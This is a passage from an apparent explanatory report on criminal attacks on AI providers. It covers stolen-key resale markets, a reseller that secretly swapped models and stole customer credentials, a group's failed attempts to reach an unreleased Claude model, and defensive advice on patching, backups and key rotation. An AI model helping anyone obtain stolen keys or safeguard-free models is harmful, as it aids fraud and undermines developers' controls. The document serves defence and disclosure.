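A criminal market supplies this access. Brokers buy stolen keys and logins and pass them to unauthorised resellers, who replace each one when it runs out. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also used its software to steal their Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

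### GTG-50020's attempt to reach an unreleased model

The Russian-speaking criminal operation GTG-50020 used to attack hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or sale. It then turned to the AI industry.

The attacker first compromised a company that sells AI services and stole its keys to models from several providers. It used the keys to continue attacking that company while also attacking unrelated targets. In a later campaign, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

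The group's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers and the group never got into Anthropic's systems. It doesn't say which defences stopped the group or how close any attempt came to succeeding.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the group wanted that model either. A stronger model would be useful to any attacker, and developers sometimes give testers versions without the usual safeguards. The case is unusual because, if the group had succeeded, it could have misused the model before its release. Keeping an unreleased model out of criminals' hands therefore depends partly on the security of outside companies that test or resell models.

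### What potential victims can do

*Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) reports Unit 42's warning that attackers already use AI to move faster than modern defences can handle. However, they still get in mostly by old methods. Anthropic's September cases involved stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. Familiar precautions still help against all of these, but organisations have less time to take them.

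Organisations can install patches sooner, starting with systems that face the internet, even though they can't control when attackers will have a working exploit. Guru and colleagues call for repairing flaws sooner after they are discovered and for less tolerance of insecure code. Some of that is up to software makers such as Google, which already uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a system called CodeMender to fix them automatically.

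Organisations should also plan for an intruder who has already got in. Some of GTG-20006's malware stopped victims' security software from receiving updates, so a computer that stops updating is worth investigating. GTG-50029 tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the intruder back in. Backups are safer if the organisation keeps some copies out of an intruder's reach and checks them before restoring them.

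Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as seriously as production credentials, which give access to a company's live services, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Developers often leave keys in public code, mobile apps and chatbots by accident, and thieves constantly search those places. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. Anthropic already requires members of its verification programme who still use keys to replace them at least every seven days. Under that rule, the key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks would have stopped working within one week, unless they had also stolen its replacement.
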